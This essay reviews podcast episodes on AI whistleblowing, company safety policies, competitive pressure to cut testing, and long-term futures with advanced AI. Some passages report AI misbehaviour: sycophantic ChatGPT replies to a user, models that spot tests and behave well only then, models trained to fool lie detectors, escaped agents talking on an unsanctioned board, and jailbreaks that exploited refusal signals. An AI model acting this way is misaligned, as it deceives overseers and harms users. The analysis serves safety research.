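Outside reviewers depend on what companies publish, but employees can see what happens before a release. Karl Koch, the podcast's guest on 7 November 2025, founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (formerly OAISIS) to support employees who find safety risks. The organisation also helped FLI assess whistleblowing policies for the Index. His episode, *What Happens When Insiders Sound the Alarm on AI?*, covers company policies, gaps in the law and a whistleblower's first steps.

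Most US whistleblower law protects people who report a violation of some other law. An employee who learns that a company has misled its investors can report securities fraud, but one who learns that it tested a dangerous model for only a few days may have nothing illegal to report, because no federal law says how long testing must take. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this argument in a June 2024 open letter that asked for a "right to warn" the public.

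California addressed part of the gap with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no other law forbids the conduct they report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection is narrow. It covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, and the risk must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It covers reports to managers and the authorities, but not to journalists. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley had introduced a broader federal bill, but Congress hadn't passed it when Koch's episode came out.

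Other laws help indirectly, because employees can report companies for breaking them. In December 2025 New York enacted the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. That month President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, as the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* newsletter notes. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the federal government can challenge one in court. In the EU, the AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and whistleblower protection was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

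A worried employee has to decide whether to speak and to whom. Lawyers in this field usually recommend getting independent legal advice before copying any documents, because taking files can break a contract even when the concern is justified. The employee can then consider how serious the danger is, how strong the evidence is, and whether somebody inside could still fix the problem. Going to a manager or a regulator usually carries less legal risk than going to the press, but it may achieve nothing. Koch's organisation runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets employees ask outside experts questions without revealing confidential information. This is useful because someone who has seen only part of a project may misjudge the danger.

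Company policies affect that decision, and most employees outside OpenAI couldn't read their company's policy before taking the job. In 2025 Koch's group and its allies started a campaign asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. At the time of the Winter Index, only OpenAI had done so. FLI rated the policies against 29 criteria and gave Google 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2, xAI 1.0, Alibaba 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai zero. A missing answer counted as zero, so a company with a good but secret policy would score badly. Still, publishing a policy takes a company little effort, and it lets applicants, regulators and lawyers check the terms.

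By July 2026 FLI considered Meta's policy scores reasonable but said the company's conduct undermined them. Meta was still enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a former employee from criticising the company. In the Winter edition FLI had cited a British MP's statement that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook director, faced a $50,000 fine for each breach of an order Meta had obtained. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily. FLI was also still asking the three Chinese companies to publish a policy.

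### Watchdogs and subpoenas

Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, a small nonprofit that applies methods from animal welfare campaigns to AI companies. Animal welfare groups persuade food companies to make public promises, such as buying only cage-free eggs, and then publicly name those that break them. The Midas Project tracks AI companies' safety commitments and watches for unannounced changes to their policies. In June 2025, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published the OpenAI Files, a collection of documents and press reports on OpenAI's restructuring, its leaders' conduct and its safety culture. Much of the material was already public, but collecting it made a pattern easier to see.

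Elon Musk was then suing to stop the restructuring. As part of the lawsuit, OpenAI served subpoenas, legal demands for documents, on several nonprofits that had criticised its plans. Johnston received one, and said that OpenAI wanted to know who had funded the Midas Project and to see its communications about the restructuring with journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees. Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation, received a similar demand. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that OpenAI also asked for his private messages about SB 53, which Encode had supported.

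Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case, and Kwon thought this raised fair questions about who was behind it. Both groups denied taking money from Musk. Johnston said he would have answered that question if OpenAI had simply asked. Calvin said Encode sent a written objection, refused to hand over his messages, and never heard back. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great".

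OpenAI's reason explains only some of the demands. A company sued by a rival may reasonably ask whether that rival is paying its critics, but messages about a state safety bill have little to do with whether OpenAI could restructure. Whatever OpenAI intended, a broad subpoena costs a small nonprofit legal fees and may discourage people from talking to it.

OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, including FLI, according to NBC News. Musk had supported FLI in its early years, so OpenAI had more reason to ask it about him than to ask the Midas Project. FLI therefore had a stake in the dispute when it released Johnston's episode as *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*, a title that presents OpenAI's motive as settled. FLI also had Sneha Revanur as one of the Index's eight reviewers that November. She is the founder and president of Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed a few months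 earlier. OpenAI still came second, and nothing suggests that she graded it unfairly, but FLI should have disclosed the connection beside the grades.

### Why companies cut testing

Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, was the guest on 12 December. The notes to the Future of Life Institute's *Why the AI Race Undermines Safety* list about 17 minutes on competition between companies. Adler had made his main point publicly in January 2025, writing that even if one laboratory wants to develop AGI responsibly, "others can still cut corners to catch up". Investors' money had already turned the laboratories into product businesses, as Parmy Olson describes, and such businesses lose customers when they release products late.

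The table below shows an invented example in which two companies each choose whether to test a model fully or cut testing short. The first number in each cell is Company A's payoff, the second is Company B's, and higher is better.

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A cuts testing | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests fully, A does better by cutting, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If B cuts, A still does better by cutting, because it gets 2 instead of 1. B faces the same choice, so both cut and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both tested. A company that tests alone gets the worst result, so good intentions don't solve this. A penalty of more than one point for cutting would solve it, because each company would then do better by testing, whatever the other did.

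The conclusion depends on the payoffs. Suppose customers punish careless companies, so a company gets only 2.5 if it cuts testing while its rival doesn't. Each company would then prefer to test as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Reliable information about rivals might be enough, and the Index, whistleblowers and watchdogs could do much to keep companies testing. If the first table is closer to the truth, they can embarrass companies, but only enforceable rules will change how companies behave.

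The evidence mostly supports the first table. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers days to assess new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That may be true, but the company was also under pressure to release. The weakened pause pledges of 2026 also fit the first table, especially those that depend on competitors.

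Adler's concern about chatbots and mental health was more immediate. In October 2025 he analysed the chats of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe over three weeks that he and ChatGPT had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. Adler found that more than 85% of a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. Later that month OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, those percentages amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures don't measure how many of them ChatGPT made worse, since some would have been ill anyway. Adler objected that OpenAI gave no earlier figures for comparison, and asked companies to publish such numbers regularly.

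Even generous testing helps less if a model can recognise a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in all of those. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 2% of tests, a fifth of the real rate. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that Yoshua Bengio chairs, found in February 2026 that models had become better at telling tests from real use. Reviewers for the Summer 2026 Index also questioned how far to rely on the main methods of inspecting a model's reasoning, partly because "detection is not prevention".

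This is one reason to consider audits before training, the subject of the last part of Adler's episode. A finished model can do harm before its release, because employees may already be using it and thieves could copy it. Before training starts, auditors can check the company's security, its plans for testing during training, and which results would make it stop training. Adler also discussed international rules, because if audits bind companies in only one country, their foreign competitors can still cut testing.

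## Would safe AI be enough for a good future?

Auditors and testers try to make sure that AI systems do what their developers intend. Three of the podcast's guests discussed the longer-term future. Adam Gleave thinks that careful engineering can probably keep AI safe enough for people to live well. David Duvenaud thinks people could lose control of their future even if every AI system follows instructions. Will MacAskill thinks that a world which avoids both unsafe AI and this loss of control might still achieve only a small part of what it could.

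### Gleave: can imperfect safeguards add up?

Gleave divides powerful AI into three levels. The show notes for the Future of Life Institute's *Can Defense in Depth Work for AI?* (2025) list his topics, and the transcript of the original interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety*, includes his reasons.

| Level | What it can do | Gleave's estimate in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful tools | Stand in for a technical expert in one field | Already here for persuasion; one to two years away for cybersecurity |
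| Powerful agents | Carry out a whole cyberattack alone, including copying themselves to other machines | Median of five to seven years; two to three possible |
| Powerful organisations | Do everything a medium-sized company does | Median of about 14 years; five possible |

The main danger from tools is that people will use them to do harm, while agents could escape human control. The last estimate means that AI able to outcompete well-run companies of people and machines might not arrive until about 2040. Many researchers expect it to arrive soon after capable agents do, because developers could copy an agent many times and have the copies work together. But Gleave expects AI's abilities to stay uneven. Models need far more examples than people do to learn something, and they don't keep learning on the job. He compares them to brilliant graduates who never get past their first day at a company.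 He thinks companies led by people will beat fully automated ones as long as people are better at something essential to running a business.

A year later, his estimate for agents looks too slow. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both models broke into a simulated company network without help in every completed run. The network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access, so they have yet to match the best human attackers against a well-defended target.

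The evidence on whole organisations is less direct. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3%. But freelance projects come with a brief, so the index doesn't test the ability to decide what is worth doing, which running a company requires. Forecasters still disagree. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil, in a debate on Patel's show that month, gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Gleave's date therefore still has informed support, though AI has improved at long tasks faster than he expected.

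His case for safety rests on *defense in depth*, which means combining several imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. A developer might filter users' requests, monitor the model's reasoning and check its answers. Suppose each of these three safeguards stops 90% of failures. If their errors are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000 failures, gets past all three. If all three miss the same cases, 1 in 10 gets through, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. Even if only 2% of failures beat every safeguard and the errors are otherwise independent, about 1 in 50 gets through, and a fourth safeguard that misses the same 2% would hardly help.

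Current safeguards probably overlap a good deal, because developers often build them from the same few models. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, broke through the safeguards on several leading models. One weakness was that a blocked request got an immediate refusal, so the attacker could tell that the first filter had caught it. Gleave compares this to guessing a PIN. A 12-digit PIN has a trillion combinations, but someone who can check one digit at a time needs at most 120 tries. He thinks most of the flaws FAR.AI found were fixable mistakes in how developers built the safeguards.

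The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, put Zvi Mowshowitz's objection to Gleave. Mowshowitz thinks defense in depth gains a little time at best, because a sufficiently capable AI would wait until it was confident of winning and then attack in ways nobody had planned for, so all the safeguards would fail together. Gleave replied that much depends on the attacker's situation. A model with one short session, no memory and no way to contact other models would find it hard to beat several independent checks at once. He added that developers can train models to attack the safeguards, which should give some warning before a real attack. He was less confident about thousands of agents running freely inside a company.

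OpenAI's escaped agents of July 2026 were close to that harder case. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Safeguards that rely on agents being unable to coordinate are therefore weaker than they look. But the agents acted before they could win outright, so people got the kind of warning that Gleave expects and Mowshowitz doubts will come.

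FAR.AI has also studied whether training can make models more honest, by penalising answers flagged by "lie detectors", other AI systems designed to spot deception. The models became much more honest in general under some training conditions, but under others they learned to fool the detector, which left them just as deceptive and harder to catch. The result depended on how freely a model could explore new behaviour, how strongly training held it to its starting point, and whether it learned from its own attempts or from existing examples. Gleave recommends keeping a separate, stronger test out of training to check whether the honesty is real. This would not help much with a model that was already very good at deception before training began.

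Gleave worries more that companies will rush the solutions to these problems than that the problems can't be solved. Steven Adler likewise fears that competition will lead companies to rush. Gleave thinks methods like these can work up to human-level AI and perhaps a little beyond. Success up to that level would not meet the Statement's condition that superintelligence be safe and controllable.

Gleave expects that, if things go fairly well, most people will live like the younger sons of European nobles, comfortably but with little influence over events. Duvenaud doubts this arrangement would last.

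### Duvenaud: losing power without a takeover

The Future of Life Institute's episode *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)* covers labour, property, culture and the state. Duvenaud had already set out the argument with five co-authors in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), and in an August 2025 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. *Gradual Disempowerment* starts from two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well: people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and these systems depend on human work and thought. If AI replaces that work, the dependence ends, and votes and purchases lose much of their force too.

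The loss could begin with jobs. Economists point out that people can still find useful work when machines are better at everything, because people and machines together produce more if each specialises. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks involving people could cost more than they contribute. Employers wouldn't want 12-year-olds at a dollar an hour, even if the law allowed it, and he expects employers to come to see adults much the same way. A hospital manager who preferred human surgeons would have to switch to machines once patients survived more often with them.

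Governments have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. Duvenaud thinks this explains much of why Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told 80,000 Hours. He mentions an account that Prussia began to educate ordinary people because armies with muskets needed capable soldiers. If a government could instead tax AI companies and command robots, it would have less to fear from a strike or a mutiny, and less reason to tolerate protest.

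Culture is the least developed part of the argument. Customs that harmed a community once tended to die out with it, but that selection pressure has weakened, and AI systems now produce a growing share of what people read and watch. Duvenaud's example is OpenAI's attempt to retire GPT-4o in 2025, which the company reversed after users attached to the model protested. He admits that those users got what they wanted, but he fears that similar attachments will lead people to campaign for giving AI systems resources and rights at human expense.

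These losses could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and media, which makes it harder to pass laws that protect workers.

Duvenaud doubts that people could protect themselves by owning the machines and receiving the profits, because property rights might not hold for a group that produced nothing and no longer understood the economy it owned. He points to English aristocrats, who owned the land and had political connections but missed most of the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. British kings similarly kept their titles but lost their power. The kings are a weak example of gradual loss, because Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown.

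A basic income would make people depend on a state that no longer needed them. Unless the total grew, one group could gain only at another's expense, so citizens would have a strong reason to fight over shares. Duvenaud compares Saudi Arabia, where oil money supports a comfortable class with little political freedom, with Norway, where a democratic government shares the wealth widely. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive a new source of income, though Norway has always needed its workers.

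Duvenaud gives two reasons aligned AI might not prevent all this. People may see a problem coming and still fail to coordinate, as they did before the First World War. A video maker with a perfectly loyal AI would still have to make clickbait if they would otherwise lose their audience to competitors. Governments and companies may also refuse to let the public have AI that is fully loyal to its users. They have good reasons to stop AI from helping people make bombs, but the same controls could stop it from helping people organise an effective protest.

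He puts the probability of doom by 2100 at 70% to 80%. By doom he means a world that has lost almost everything he values, even if some people are technically still alive. The figure covers more than gradual disempowerment, since he thinks the most likely course is a partial loss of influence followed by a failure of alignment or a faster takeover. It also depends on his values, and he would lower it to 5% or 10% if he considered a future full of intelligent beings shaped by competition to be good. He expects competition to win in the long run but calls his intuitions about this very weak.

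Tom Davidson, a researcher, challenges the economic step in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If they earn wages, competition from new copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments can tax whatever is left. AI could also invest on people's behalf. Davidson concludes that economic power would be concentrated among fewer people but wouldn't pass to machines. This is a good answer to the claim that humanity as a whole loses control, but it is less reassuring for people without capital, who would still depend on taxes that others controlled.

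Other critics expect people to ask aligned AI whether their institutions are heading for trouble, and then to change course. Shareholders and presidents don't want to lose power, so selfishness alone might stop them from handing it over. Defenders of the paper reply that a group that lets AI pursue power without limits will tend to beat one that insists on keeping people in charge.

How much this matters depends on how the winner treats the loser. Suppose two countries start out equal, and the one that keeps people in charge grows by 8% a year while the other grows by 10%. After 50 years the cautious country is 47 times richer than it was, but its rival's economy is two and a half times as large. The cautious country's people would be fine unless the rival refused to leave them alone, in which case they would be in serious danger. Duvenaud's conclusion therefore depends on severe military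 or political competition as well as economic competition, and an enforceable agreement between the two countries would weaken that conclusion considerably.

Gleave objects that a slow decline gives people time to respond. FAR.AI began using AI to screen job applicants because it was receiving so many AI-written applications. If FAR.AI started making bad hires, it could change its methods, and other companies would have a reason to sell it better ones. He expects people to lose some control in this way, but not all of it. His objection is strongest where the people harmed still have money or votes, and Duvenaud worries that they will have less of both.

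*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption, common to gradual scenarios, that AI progress will continue without interruption. A war, a shortage of computing power or a legal ban could interrupt it. Progress showed little sign of stopping in 2026, but the scenario may need it to continue for several more decades.

### MacAskill: how good could the future be?

Even if people kept control and wealth, they might use them badly. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates two ways to improve the future. *Surviving* (*S*) is the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. *Flourishing* (*F*) is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is then *S* × *F*.

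MacAskill's example, which is close to his own view, assumes an 80% chance of survival and, if we survive, a future worth 10% of the best feasible one. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the risk, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising the future's value from 10% to 12.5% of the best feasible one would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

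A future without catastrophe could have a value of only 10% if value is the product of several factors, as it is in one of the essays, written with Fin Moorhouse. One serious failure can then spoil the result. In an invented example with five independent factors, a society that gets each one 60% right achieves 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of what it could.

Moral error is one possible failure. If most future minds are digital and capable of suffering, treating them as property could be an enormous disaster. If they feel nothing, giving them most of the world's resources would be a waste. Past societies accepted slavery without thinking they were making a mistake, and ours may have similar blind spots.

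People have usually been able to correct such errors later. *Lock-in* would prevent this by making values or institutions very hard to change for a very long time. A dictator with automated police wouldn't need the loyalty of human officers, and AI could keep enforcing the dictator's rules long after their death. MacAskill therefore wants to reach what he calls "viatopia", rather than build a particular ideal society. In viatopia, the risk of catastrophe is low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions carefully while keeping their options open.

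The Future of Life Institute's *We're Not Ready for AGI (with Will MacAskill)* has chapters on several ways to handle disagreement. In moral trade, people with different values each give up what matters less to them. Someone who wants to preserve nature on Earth could make a deal with someone who wants to fill distant planets with happy people, and both could get most of what they want. Threats complicate this, because a group could gain by threatening to do what others most hate.

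Almost 13 minutes of the episode are about making deals with misaligned AI. The idea is that an AI with the wrong goals might cooperate if people offered it something it wanted. If it disliked risk, it might prefer a small guaranteed payment to a one-in-five chance of seizing everything. But no court would enforce a promise to an AI, and people might not be able to tell whether the AI was keeping its side of the deal.

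Space governance matters because nearly all physical resources lie beyond Earth, and whoever reaches them first could gain a lasting advantage. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space but contains little about who may use the resources there. Duvenaud cites a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about settlers who burn through resources to spread as fast as possible. Without rules, such settlers could reach resources before anyone who would put them to better use.

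MacAskill regards tractability as the strongest objection to his view. In his example, one extra percentage point of *F* is worth eight times as much as one extra point of *S*, so work on survival would still come first if a point of *S* were more than eight times easier to gain. Engineers can test a safeguard this year, but nobody can check whether an essay on space law will improve the distant future. MacAskill therefore claims only that the two kinds of work are about equally important.

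It is also unclear what "10% of the best feasible future" measures. On some moral views, value keeps rising with the number of happy lives, so a society confined to Earth achieves almost nothing compared with one that settles the galaxy. On others, extra lives or pleasures add less and less, and a peaceful, prosperous Earth might already be worth 80%. If *F* started at 80%, with *S* unchanged, raising either to 100% would add the same amount, 0.16. The factor of 36 therefore comes largely from a moral judgment. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls the central argument "surprisingly robust" but finds "excessive speculation" about how the future will go. MacAskill warns that such abstract reasoning can lead people astray, and he doesn't ask anyone to abandon common sense for it.

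### Where the three agree and disagree

None of the three thinks that well-behaved AI systems would be enough for a good future. Gleave, the most optimistic, compares the danger to factory farming, which persists because it is cheap even though few people want animals to suffer. Companies might likewise prefer AI systems that lived in fear of being shut down if those systems worked harder. Duvenaud sees competition as the main threat to everything people value, and MacAskill includes the rights of digital beings among the problems to work on now.

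Gleave thinks his comfortable nobles would be far better off than we are, even if they had missed something better still. Duvenaud also expects a pleasant early period, perhaps a long one, but thinks it would end when land or energy became scarce and people had to compete with machines for them. On MacAskill's scale, the same society might be worth only a tenth of what was possible, even if it survived indefinitely.

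Their estimates also lead to different priorities. Suppose the chance of survival is 25%, roughly what Duvenaud's figure implies. If the future after survival would be 10% as good as a perfect one, making it perfect would still add three times as much value as guaranteeing survival. If it would be 50% as good, the ratio is reversed. Even someone as pessimistic as Duvenaud would have to estimate how good a surviving future would be without further efforts to improve it before choosing what to work on.

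Duvenaud and MacAskill also disagree about lock-in. Duvenaud says that people want to lock in their values, at least broadly and abstractly, because competition will otherwise replace them. He suspects that only strong global coordination could do this, and admits that such coordination could also make a bad outcome permanent. MacAskill thinks committing to a particular vision now would be a great mistake. Duvenaud would accept locking in a way for people to change their minds, which narrows the disagreement.

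Gleave relies more on companies and governments to fix problems as they appear, which requires someone to notice the harm and have the power to act. In Duvenaud's scenario, people notice the harm but no longer have that power. A society making one of MacAskill's moral errors might never notice anything wrong, even if it had the power to correct the error.
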